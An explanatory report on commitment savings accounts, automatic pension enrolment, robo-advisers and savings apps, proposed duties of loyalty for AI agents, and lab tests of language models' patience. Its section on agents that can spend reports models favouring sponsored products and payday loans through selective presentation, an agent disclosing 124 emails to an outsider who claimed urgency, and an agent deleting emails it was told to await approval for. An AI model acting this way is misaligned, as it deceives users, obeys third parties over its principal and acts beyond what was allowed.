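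Charitable causes can justify a longer horizon, and charities are generally exempt from legal limits on accumulating income. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He told the trustees to reinvest the income for 100 years, spend most of the money on public purposes, and then let the rest grow for another century. The results were modest, with less than $5 million in Boston's fund by 1990 and less than half that in Philadelphia's. But because Franklin had set two payout dates, both cities eventually received the money.

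## Field evidence: commitment accounts and automatic saving

In 2003 a rural bank in the Philippines began offering savings accounts that customers could not withdraw from until they reached a date or target amount they had chosen. The accounts worked like a small version of Franklin's gift to Boston and Philadelphia, which neither city could spend before the dates he had set.

### A locked account

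Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this account, called SEED, on 1,777 current and former clients of the Green Bank of Caraga. They chose half at random to be offered the account. Marketers visited another quarter only to urge them to save in an ordinary account, and the researchers left the last quarter alone. SEED paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so its only attraction was the lock. Marketers offered it to 710 people, and 202 (28%) opened one.

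A year later, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group chosen for the offer, including those who turned the account down, than in the group left alone. That gain was about 81% of what clients had held at the start. The estimate is shaky, and Ashraf and colleagues could not rule out that the 288-peso gain over clients who had only a marketing visit was due to chance. They had firmer evidence that the offer made people about 6 percentage points more likely than the marketing visit did to increase their savings by over a fifth, so the lock seems to have helped a minority.

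A lock prevents withdrawals but does not make anyone deposit money, and half of the 202 accounts never received a second deposit. The bank also offered to transfer money automatically from a client's other account into the locked one. This was the closest the trial came to an agent that saves for someone, and only 2 of the 202 clients chose it. Many said they rarely used their other accounts, so the figure is weak evidence that people dislike delegating. By contrast, 167 clients paid a small fee for a locked box that only the bank had a key to, although anyone could have broken it open.

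The bank released money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official letter. Amador and colleagues left this kind of verification of needs out of their model. Nobody used the exception in the first six months.

Women whose answers to questions about money now or later showed present bias were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account. This fits the theory that people who know about their bias want commitment. For men, the difference was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. The lock also kept other people from spending the savings, and some clients probably needed that protection from a husband or relative. *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) found that the offer had given married women more say in household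 decisions a year later. According to *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the trial, married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances.

After two and a half years the gain had shrunk to 33%, which Ashraf and colleagues could no longer distinguish from zero. Even clients who had used the account heavily stopped using it after the first year. The researchers suspect that the bank would have to return to each client and help set a new goal, which would probably cost more than such small depositors bring in. An AI agent could prompt clients to set new goals for almost nothing, so it might well preserve the gain.

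### Penalties that people chose themselves

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested an account that required regular deposits at another bank in the same region. The 913 participants, nearly all women, lived in low- and middle-income areas and expected a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. Marketers offered everyone a free ordinary account and helped most of them write a savings plan with weekly or fortnightly instalments. John then offered a randomly chosen half of the participants the option to make their instalments binding. Another randomly chosen quarter could lock their savings on the same terms as SEED, and the rest received no further offer.

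Clients who accepted the instalment account set their own penalty, which had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest of their savings. John chose a charity because many local people distrusted banks and might have suspected the bank of wanting them to fail.

| Account | Accepted the offer | Average extra savings in the group offered it | Kept it up |
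|---|---|---|---|
| SEED, locked | 28% | 411 pesos after 12 months | 50% made a second deposit |
| John's locked account | 42% | 148 pesos after about 4.5 months | 21% made a second deposit |
| John's instalment account | 27% | 429 pesos after about 4.5 months | 45% completed their plan |

The two locked accounts raised savings by almost the same amount, 34 pesos a month for SEED and 33 for John's, which makes both results more credible. The instalment account raised savings nearly three times as much. Participants offered either of John's accounts were also more likely to buy what they had been saving for, but those offered the locked account borrowed for it more often.

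Of the 114 people with an instalment account, 63 defaulted on the contract they had designed. Of these, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit, and 31 lost everything they had paid in. Bad luck doesn't explain this well, because participants reported emergencies such as illness or lost work at a rate of about 3% a week, while 31% of account holders gave up after a single deposit. Emergencies would also have spread the defaults over the whole plan instead of bunching them at the start.

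John argues that many clients had set the penalty too low. Four in five chose the minimum. Take the employee from the first section, who gives up 6 units now to get 10 later and needs a later penalty above 2 to do so. Suppose they are slightly overconfident and expect their β to be 0.55 instead of 0.5. A penalty of 1 then looks sufficient, because 0.55 × (10 + 1) = 6.05, just above 6. On payday, the true figure is 0.5 × (10 + 1) = 5.5, so the employee spends the money and pays the penalty. In John's model, even slight overconfidence leads people to choose too small a penalty, and those who sign up would have done better without the account. Completely naive people never sign up, and people who know their β either choose a large enough penalty or refuse.

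The survey evidence for this explanation is suggestive. To measure how well people knew themselves, John asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant dinners to use over two years, and compared how many they would ideally eat in the first year with how many they would be tempted to eat. Among people who showed present bias in choices about money, those who admitted little temptation were more likely to open an instalment account and default on it, and those who admitted more chose higher penalties. But only 22% of defaulters showed present bias in the money choices, against 17% of all participants, so present bias measured this way directly explains few of the defaults. Clients with little say over the household budget and those who had emergencies also defaulted more often.

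Some clients learned from defaulting. When the bank offered the account again, 71% of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed their plan.

Locked accounts can also cost people money. Clients who chose a target amount could not withdraw anything until they reached it, and 85% of them never made another deposit. Like most Philippine banks, this one charged dormancy fees, usually after two years, that would eventually use up the balance. The bank captures this money without deceiving anyone, because it gains only when the customer forgets the account.

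John compared earlier trials of commitment devices and found that often well under half of the people who signed up followed through. In one trial, smokers in the Philippines staked their savings on passing a nicotine test after six months, and 66% failed and lost an average of 277 pesos. The offer still did some good, raising the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points. In a trial by Brune and colleagues, farmers could have their harvest earnings paid straight into a locked account, so they had nothing further to do to follow through, but only 5.5% of those offered this arrangement took it.

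### Saving that starts by itself

Automatic enrolment avoids the problem of low demand. Most of the research is on the 401(k), an American workplace pension into which employees pay part of their salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review 25 years of this work, much of it their own.

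The best-known early result comes from Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). When a large American company began enrolling new staff in its retirement plan automatically, participation among employees with 3 to 15 months' service rose from 37% to 86%. Nearly two thirds of those enrolled kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment. At another firm with automatic enrolment, participation fell by only 8 percentage points when the employer stopped matching contributions, so defaults seem to influence participation more than financial incentives do.

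People also stay at a default that is too low. One employer raised its default contribution from 3% of pay to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full match. Among staff with 15 to 24 months' service, 28% contributed exactly 3% under the old default, compared with 4% under the new one.

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed *Save More Tomorrow* to raise pension contributions gradually. Employees agree in advance to contribute part of their future pay rises, and can withdraw at any time. They give up nothing when they agree, and once the rise arrives, continuing takes no effort. In their 2004 study, participants' saving rose from 3.5% of income to 13.6% over 40 months. But the participants had chosen to join, so they may have been unusually willing to save more. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler (2013) found that about 25% of employees accepted automatic increases when they had to ask for them,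 and about 85% when the increases were the default.

American lawmakers acted on these findings with a 2006 law that encouraged employers to adopt both features and a 2022 law that requires most new 401(k) plans to have them.

### A much smaller effect over a career

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, looked again at how much these policies add to retirement savings. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both for new staff only between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before it.

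The researchers calculated the steady contribution rate that would have produced each employee's pension balance at departure, after subtracting forfeited employer contributions and cash withdrawals. Suppose a firm enrols someone at 3% of pay and contributes another 1.5%. During the first year, the person seems to be saving 4.5%. If they leave after two years but must stay three to keep the employer's contributions, the rate falls to 3%. If they then withdraw half the balance in cash, it falls to 1.5%.

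Projecting forward from the first year, as earlier studies suggest, gives an average increase in saving of 2.6 percentage points of income across the nine firms. The full calculation gives 0.6 points. For a person earning $40,000 a year for 40 years, with a 5% return, the extra savings at retirement would be about $126,000 under the first estimate and $29,000 under the second. Still, at the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, saving rose by 0.6 points, about a fifth of what employees hired earlier were saving. The table shows how the estimate for these four firms shrinks.

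| What the estimate takes into account | Rise in the saving rate (points of income) |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 |
| Employer money forfeited by people who leave early | 1.5 |
| Cash withdrawn on leaving | 0.6 |

Employees who had to enrol themselves raised their contributions over time, and the gap between them and automatically enrolled employees narrowed at most of the firms. Automatic enrolment also seems to have held down some people's contributions. At one firm with a 5% default, where staff already saved a lot, the gap in total contributions fell from 2.3% of income to 0.6% within a year. Employees were less passive than economists had supposed. About half of those still at the four firms after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice after their fourth month.

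In a wider group of 21 plans with automatic increases, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The 85% reported earlier was much higher because that study mostly recorded whether people had opted out before their first increase was due, not whether their contributions then rose. Most people who accepted an increase would probably have raised their contributions anyway, since people hired before the policy raised theirs almost as fast. In plans run by the investment firm Vanguard, acceptance was between 60% and 63%. Even if the nine firms had matched those rates, automatic increases alone would have added only 0.9 points of income, compared with the 0.2 that Choi and colleagues estimated.

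Among new employees in Vanguard's plans with automatic features, 29% leave their jobs within a year and 52% within three. Some leave before the policy has affected them, and those who join another firm with automatic increases start again at the lowest rate. Many also forfeit employer contributions. This usually reduces what the employer has to contribute later, so part of the gain from patience goes back to the firm.

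On average, employees withdrew 42% of their balance when they left their jobs, although people under 59½ usually pay a 10% tax penalty as well as income tax. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the owner a cheque without asking, so the default for these accounts worked against saving. Nearly all of the money in them left the pension system, compared with about half in accounts just above $1,000. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the people it brought in withdrew a larger share of their balances than those hired earlier.

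These figures come from nine firms, and the estimate for automatic increases alone comes from only two. That estimate was 0.7 points before the researchers adjusted for differences such as pay and age between the two groups of staff, and 0.2 points after. The calculation also assumes that people repeat the same pattern in every later job. But larger samples show similar losses. Alight, the firm that supplied the data, reports that 40% of departing workers among its more than 2 million participants withdraw everything.

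### Present bias on both sides

Present bias helps explain both why people stay in the plan and why they later withdraw the money. Choi and colleagues draw on a model by Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Maxted (2022) for this explanation. Opting out takes effort, so even employees who want to leave the plan may put it off, through the same procrastination that stopped them from joining. When they leave the job, they can take the balance as cash and enjoy it immediately, while the benefit of keeping it saved comes only in retirement.

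If β is 0.7 and money is otherwise worth as much to the person in retirement as now, a dollar left in the pension feels worth 70 cents. A dollar withdrawn gives 90 cents after the 10% penalty, with income tax due in either case. The person therefore withdraws the money, and only a penalty above 30% would stop them.

But some withdrawals may be sensible. Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, points out that a few thousand dollars may be welcome to someone between jobs. Choi and colleagues do not estimate how much of the withdrawn money met such needs, and counting all of it as lost retirement saving doesn't show whether people were worse off. Locking the money would stop sensible withdrawals along with the rest. Beshears and colleagues suggest combining tighter limits on pension withdrawals with a separate emergency fund that employees would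 also pay into automatically.

### Saving with one hand and borrowing with the other

Beshears and colleagues have studied in two countries whether people borrow more when they save automatically. In the United States, they linked the pension records of civilian Army employees to their credit files. After four years, automatic enrolment at 3% had added 4.1% of a year's pay to total contributions, and they found no significant change in credit scores or most types of debt.

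When Britain made automatic enrolment compulsory, the government randomly assigned starting dates to employers with fewer than 30 staff, so researchers could compare similar workers who started at different times. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as credit cards and personal loans. Borrowing therefore offset about a fifth of the new saving. The American study was too small to rule out an effect of this size.

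The British workers defaulted on loans slightly less often, and their average credit scores rose a little. The share with a mortgage also rose by 0.6 percentage points a year, which added debt but also homes. If a fifth of the American gain of 0.6 points were offset in the same way, about half a point would remain. This estimate is rough at best, because the two countries' pensions differ, and British workers cannot normally withdraw the money when they change jobs.

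### What an agent could add or undo

Payroll saving works well while nobody touches it, but becomes less effective whenever something prompts or allows a change. The automatic plan belongs to the employer, so contributions stop when the job ends. An AI agent working for the employee could arrange the same contribution rate at the next firm and move the old balance there before it was paid out by cheque. Choi and colleagues suggest that a system for carrying contribution rates between jobs could make automatic saving much more effective. The agent could also warn someone about to resign that staying six more weeks would let them keep the employer's contributions.

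Devices that deal with only one account can move a problem elsewhere. Medina (2021), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that reminders to pay credit card bills led people to pay more in overdraft fees. An agent that could see all of a person's accounts might notice when pension contributions were adding to credit card debt. It might also learn from a first default that the penalty had been too low, but the person would still have to agree to a higher one.

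The same abilities could weaken the default. Economists usually attribute its strength to the trouble of changing it. In Choukhmane's (2024) model, which Choi and colleagues describe, workers stay with their employer's default partly because joining, leaving or changing a contribution rate costs them $250. If a person can tell an agent to cut their pension contributions and it fills in the forms, most of that cost disappears. People who have been meaning to join and people who are tempted to leave would both act sooner. Keeping people saving would then require a notice period or a similar obstacle in place of the paperwork.

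None of the devices in these studies acted on its own judgment or adapted to the person. The locked accounts held money, the instalment contracts collected fixed sums, and the pension plans took a set share of pay and raised it on set dates. None assessed a client's reason for a withdrawal or saved less in a month when the client's income fell. The studies therefore do not show whether people would leave an active agent alone as they do a payroll deduction. The record of automatic increases gives some reason to doubt that they would. Choi and colleagues think the employees they studied may have refused increases more often than Vanguard's because each increase was more noticeable. An agent that changes the plan every month might give its principal twelve occasions a year to object.

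The studies also provide little evidence about how a profit-seeking provider would use this kind of discretion. The Green Bank paid the same interest on locked and ordinary savings, and John sent the penalties to charity so that the bank would gain nothing from default. An AI provider that decided how much to save, when to release the money and what to charge would face incentives that both trials were designed to remove.

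## Deployed services: robo-advisers and savings apps

Robo-advisers have worked under those incentives for more than a decade, and so have savings apps, which work out how much a customer can spare and move it elsewhere. The services with the best records do not rely on language models, but they hold customers' money, act without asking each time and earn money from how they act, as a savings agent would.

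### How a robo-adviser works

In early 2019 the largest robo-adviser with human staff was Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which managed $115 billion. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, studied it with data from Vanguard, where Utkus worked. The service goes through these steps:

1. The customer answers questions about their goals, age, time horizon and tolerance for risk.
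2. An algorithm assigns them to one of five "glide paths", which set the mix of shares and bonds and how it changes over time. It also estimates their chance of reaching their goals.
3. A human adviser explains the plan and may adjust it within fixed limits. Nothing happens until the customer accepts.
4. The service trades automatically until the portfolio matches the plan.
5. Every quarter the algorithm checks the portfolio and trades again if it has drifted far from the target, which investors call rebalancing.
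6. Vanguard charges 0.30% a year on balances below $5 million, on top of the charges of the funds themselves.

People who invest for themselves often own too few companies, favor their own country's shares, choose expensive funds or leave too much in cash. A robo-adviser corrects these errors, but most of them have nothing to do with present bias, which affects how much a person spends now. A robo-adviser only decides how to invest the money a person has already handed over. Customers can also quit, so it does not hold them to a spending plan. Idle cash may be a partial exception, because someone who keeps meaning to invest it is procrastinating, like an employee who never raises their pension contribution. A robo-adviser reduces that task to a single decision.

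### Who gained from robo-advice

Rossi and Utkus followed 82,526 people who had managed their own investments until they signed up between 2015 and 2017. The median customer was 65 years old and had $282,450 invested. The service changed the average portfolio a great deal:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 47% | 83% |
| International funds | 10% | 32% |
| Bonds | 24% | 40% |
| Cash and money market funds | 22% | 1% |
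| Yearly fund charges | 0.19% | 0.09% |

The study compared each investor's Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, with the stock market's. Before advice, the average investor's ratio was 0.014 below the market's, and six months after signing up it was 0.115 above. The improvement came mainly from lower risk, not higher returns. It was larger for people who had held a lot of cash or traded heavily, and smaller for those who already used index funds. People with expensive, volatile or poorly diversified portfolios were the most likely to sign up and the least likely to leave.

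Customers' average total cost roughly doubled, from 0.19% to 0.39% a year, because an advisory fee of up to 0.30 percentage points outweighed a 0.10-point fall in fund charges. On the median balance, customers paid about $565 more a year for a steadier portfolio.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a simpler tool that an Indian brokerage firm offered its clients for free. It used past prices to calculate the best balance of risk and return among the client's shares and up to 15 others that the firm had chosen. The client then carried out all the trades with one click.

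After using the tool, clients who had owned fewer than five stocks diversified more, took less risk and earned better returns. Clients who had owned more than ten traded more, but their average performance did not change. The researchers measured trading by the fees that clients paid, so these clients also paid more in fees. The firm probably gained from them even though it charged nothing for the advice.

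To test whether the tool caused the changes, D'Acunto and colleagues used days when the firm's advisers phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who did not pick up. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, but people who answer and agree to try the tool may differ from those who miss the call.

The tool also weakened three common habits without removing them: selling winning shares sooner than losing ones, buying whatever has recently risen, and trading mostly the best and worst performers in a portfolio. D'Acunto and colleagues warn that asking the client to approve every trade leaves room for poor self-control. Vanguard's service trades automatically once the customer accepts the plan. Rossi and Utkus think this automation matters a great deal, and cite an earlier experiment in which very few German households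 followed free, unbiased advice they had to carry out themselves.

Neither study examined whether people saved more. Vanguard's median customer had built up a large sum before using the service, so the results are weak evidence about people who spend their pay as it arrives.

### What a yearly fee adds up to

Providers quote fees per year, which makes them look small. If a provider takes a share f of the balance every year, a customer who leaves the money alone for 40 years keeps (1 − f)⁴⁰ of what they would have had without the fee. With a fee of 1%, that is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the customer loses about 33% to fees. These percentages don't depend on the return. The table converts them to dollars, assuming a 5% return.

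| Yearly fee | $10,000 after 40 years | Share lost on a single deposit | Share lost on equal yearly deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,400 | none | none |
| 0.25% | $63,700 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.30% | $62,400 | 11% | 7% |
| 1% | $47,100 | 33% | 22% |

The loss on regular deposits is smaller because the later ones pay the fee for fewer years.

Whether a fee is worth paying depends on what the person would have done alone. For the person without heirs who faces a 2% yearly risk of death, a yearly fee of f is as bad as losing 1 − (1 − f)²⁵ of their wealth today, because the spending they care about lies 25 years ahead on average. If β is 0.7, an agent that holds them to their plan is worth about 7% of their wealth, and a fee of about 0.27% a year uses up the whole gain. If β is 0.5, the agent is worth about 25% of their wealth, and it takes a fee of about 1.1% a year to use up the gain.

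Vanguard's 0.30% fee would therefore be too high for a mildly biased person even if the service held them to their plan, which it doesn't. To be worth the fee, the service has to invest better than the customer would have. It may well do so for many customers, but that gain comes from diversification, not patience.

### Cash that earned money for Schwab

A service can also charge without a visible fee. Charles Schwab, an American brokerage firm, advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets, describes how the firm made money. The robo-adviser kept part of each portfolio in cash and moved it to Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between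 the interest it earned and the interest it paid the clients.

Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash from March 2015 to November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Over much the same period, Vanguard's service cut its customers' cash to 1%. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount, but its own analyses showed that, in most market conditions, clients would earn less for the same risk because of the cash. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

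The cost to clients depended on what the cash would otherwise have earned. If other investments of similar risk paid 4 percentage points more a year than cash, holding 6% of the portfolio in cash would cost a client about 0.24% of the portfolio a year, and holding 29.4% would cost about 1.2%. Over 40 years, these costs would reduce the final balance by roughly 9% and 38%.

Clients would have had trouble noticing the shortfall. They could presumably see the cash in their accounts but not what Schwab's analysts had calculated, and half a point a year is hard to tell from bad luck. Some clients sued over the cash, claiming up to $500 million, but a court dismissed their class action the week before the SEC settlement, InvestmentNews reported. SEC examiners helped build the agency's case, which ended in June 2022, more than three years after the period it covered. Schwab's subsidiaries agreed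 to pay harmed clients $187 million, consisting of about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Schwab defended the design in a statement excerpted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, saying that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting the firm hold part of their money in cash. That is a reasonable bargain at the low end, where the cost in the example is close to what other robo-advisers charge. But clients can agree to that cost only if they know about it, and the SEC charged that Schwab had not told them.

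### The savings app that overdrew accounts

Hello Digit, a San Francisco firm, sold something much closer to the agent that the employee needs. Customers gave its app access to their current accounts. An algorithm used their transactions to work out when and how much they could save, then moved the money to accounts in Digit's name at partner banks. The money went into a "Rainy Day Fund" unless customers chose another goal, such as a holiday. Digit charged $5 a month and promised that it "never transfers more than you can afford".

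The CFPB, the American regulator of consumer finance, found in August 2022 that the savings app Digit had routinely overdrawn customers' accounts, causing their banks to charge them fees. JD Supra's *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine*, a legal summary, reports that 1–2% of users were affected and that, according to the regulator, Digit knew its algorithm sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate data. Digit could read its customers' transactions, as an agent would have to do to verify their needs, but it still misjudged how much some of them could spare.

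These customers noticed at once, because a fee appeared on their bank statements. Digit had promised to cover any overdraft fee it caused. It received complaints about overdrafts every day, and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement after 2017. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action*, a credit union association's article that quotes the order, explains that Digit reimbursed each user for at most two overdrafts and refused people who had cancelled their subscription or disconnected their account because of an overdraft. This refusal was also an exit penalty, but it protected the provider rather than the customer's plan.

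Customers could not have detected the second breach from their own balances. Digit pooled their savings, which earned more interest than separate accounts would have. When it moved to a monthly fee in 2017, Digit told customers that it would no longer keep any of that interest. The CFPB found that it went on keeping a significant amount. Digit paid customers a quarterly bonus, but they had no way of knowing what the pool had earned.

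Digit paid a $2.7 million penalty and agreed to repay customers at least $68,145, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*. That minimum is less than a dollar for each reimbursement request Digit had received, although it had already paid some of them. The repayments covered overdraft claims it had refused, and the CFPB announced no repayments for the interest. Like Schwab, Digit did not admit the findings.

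Even without overdrafts, the service was expensive for the people who most needed help with saving. A charge of $60 a year is 12% of a $500 balance, 1% of a $6,000 balance and 0.25% of a $24,000 balance. In the Schwab example, even the largest cash allocation would cost someone with $500 only about $6 a year. A hidden charge can therefore be cheaper than an open one, and banning conflicts of interest could leave small savers with flat fees they cannot afford.

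### Agents that can spend

Agents built on language models extend the same conflict to many more decisions, because one agent may shop, pay bills and choose a savings account. Rivo's service already moves customers' idle cash into Treasury bills. In April 2025, Amazon introduced an agent that buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app, and in May 2026 it made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising affects its recommendations.

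There is evidence that current models will favor a sponsor. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 study in which Wu and co-authors tested 23 language models as shopping advisers. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents without revealing the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, told them to. They did this mostly through omission and selective presentation, without outright lies. A savings agent that promoted payday loans would work against the saving it was meant to encourage.

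Outsiders can also get an agent to act against its user's interests. Cheong and colleagues describe a test in which an agent disclosed 124 emails, some with bank account details, because someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. Agents can fail without outside interference too. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, in February 2026 a Meta researcher told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted them anyway. Neither case involved savings, but an agent that moves money needs the same access and must also follow its user's instructions.

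### A duty of loyalty

When a person acts for someone else, American law requires them to put the principal's interests first and take no secret profit. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would extend this duty to the firms behind an AI agent without new legislation. They propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on the firms that build and run such agents, beginning with finance and healthcare. The duty would cover only what the user has delegated, and would require firms to:

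- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent
- avoid steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user
- use the data they gather only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees otherwise
- obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

The brief argues that disclosure alone is not enough, because it helps only customers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and another service to switch to. It argues that private lawsuits won't do enough either, because users rarely see the breach and each of them loses little. The interest Digit kept fits that description closely. The brief therefore also asks Congress to require firms to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. Senator Mark Warner's bill, published in June 2026 and still a draft,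 would require agent providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense.

Cheong and colleagues are more doubtful that these duties can work. They argue that liability cannot deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. The Stanford proposal addresses this by putting the duty on the firms. Cheong and colleagues also argue that a completely loyal agent could be dangerous because it would ignore its provider's safety rules. Limiting the duty to the delegated task, as the brief proposes, would reduce this conflict but would still require an exception for instructions that harm other people.

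Their objection about proof is harder to answer. Several firms may have shaped the agent, and a harmed customer may be unable to show whose decision caused the loss. Holding all of them liable would punish firms that had little control. The Schwab and Digit cases were simpler because each firm ran its own algorithm and profited from it, and Schwab's internal analyses recorded what the cash cost. With a language model, an investigator could ask for the system prompt, but a bias from training might leave no written trace, and the model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to firms that hold the evidence, and holding firms liable for certain kinds of harm even without fault.

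The Schwab case also shows that a duty needs someone to check that firms comply with it. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 already imposed such duties on advisory firms when Schwab launched its robo-adviser, but clients still waited more than seven years for the settlement. A regulator might have acted sooner with a public register and compulsory incident reports.

The consent requirement could also harm savers. If an agent must ask before every transfer, it asks on payday, when the employee is most likely to refuse. A better rule would let the employee consent once to the whole plan and withdraw that consent with a month's notice.

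A loyal agent must also decide which self to serve when the employee asks for the money early. A provider that charges a percentage of the balance earns more by refusing, so its claim to be protecting the planning self deserves suspicion. A flat fee would remove that motive, but it would have to be well below Digit's $60 a year for someone with $500 to come out ahead.

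## Laboratory tests: AI patience and AI advice

Even if a provider is loyal and charges a fair fee, the AI model behind its savings agent may lean towards money now or money later. Most of the evidence comes from asking language models the questions psychologists use to measure patience in people.

### A patience questionnaire

Kirby and colleagues developed the 27-question Monetary Choice Questionnaire and used it to compare heroin users with other people. Each question offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The scoring assumes that a person values an amount A, due in D days, at

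V = A / (1 + kD).

The discount rate k measures how fast value falls with delay, so a higher k means more impatience. Someone with a k of about 0.25 would find the $31 and the $85 equally attractive, since 85 / (1 + 0.25 × 7) is about 31. Taking the $31 therefore implies a higher k, and waiting implies a lower one. Researchers give each person the k that fits the most answers.

Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked four models the questions for *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are small and can be downloaded by anyone. The last column of the table converts each k into dollars.

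| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 due in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin users in treatment | 0.025 | $57 |

Taken literally, the scores imply that even the most patient models would not save at 5% interest. With a k of 0.0016, $100 today is worth as much as $158 in a year. The Danes in the wealth study also gave answers that implied very high discount rates, yet many of them had savings. Such scores are better for ranking respondents than for predicting what they would do with a fund. They also can't isolate present bias, because the smaller sum is always available today.

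Rios-Sialer and colleagues then gave the two Qwen models a harder test. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and raised the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the answer switched from "now" to "later". Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions, but the median k at those points was 0.018, less patient than the human average. When asked to reason briefly before answering, it had a switching point on only 10 questions. On one of the others, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the $31 would be available immediately. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 questions without reasoning and 12 with it. So a model can look very patient on the standard questions and still refuse a twentyfold return. The researchers did not run this test on Claude or Gemini.

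### Choices that miss a deadline

A savings agent also has to meet deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts asked for the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is one, two or five years, only the six-month option pays out in time.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model the team studied most closely, chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. It mostly took whichever option the prompt listed first. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the ten-year option 92% of the time when the period was five years. An agent that made this mistake would lock up an employee's house deposit until long after they planned to buy.

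The leading commercial models in the test, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the option that could arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases. The researchers suspect that the Claude models followed a crude rule, taking the early payment for any period under ten years. But that rule always gives the right answer with these two payment dates, so the test cannot show whether the models used it. Better evidence is that the smaller Claude models began to choose by position when the period was 20 or 50 years.

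When the prompt gave no period, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Waiting took little patience, since even the smallest ten-year sum amounts to a return of about 18% a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time the prompt listed it second but only 23% of the time when the prompt listed it first, so its overall rate of 62% is not good evidence of mild patience.

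### Changing a model's patience

The simplest way to make an agent more patient would be to tell it to be. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues tried this with 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025). They asked each model to choose between a few cents soon and slightly more in about a month, then calculated the discount factor its answers implied. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, became clearly more patient when told to be future-oriented and less patient when told to be present-oriented. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and Llama 3.1 8B gave scattered answers to the same question.

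The two models that followed the instructions also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. Both tended to choose later payments when told they were an AI. The highest discount factor the test could record was 0.95, which corresponds to preferring 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents now. That return would nearly double a saver's money in a year, so the test can't distinguish among savers who would accept the lower returns that real accounts pay.

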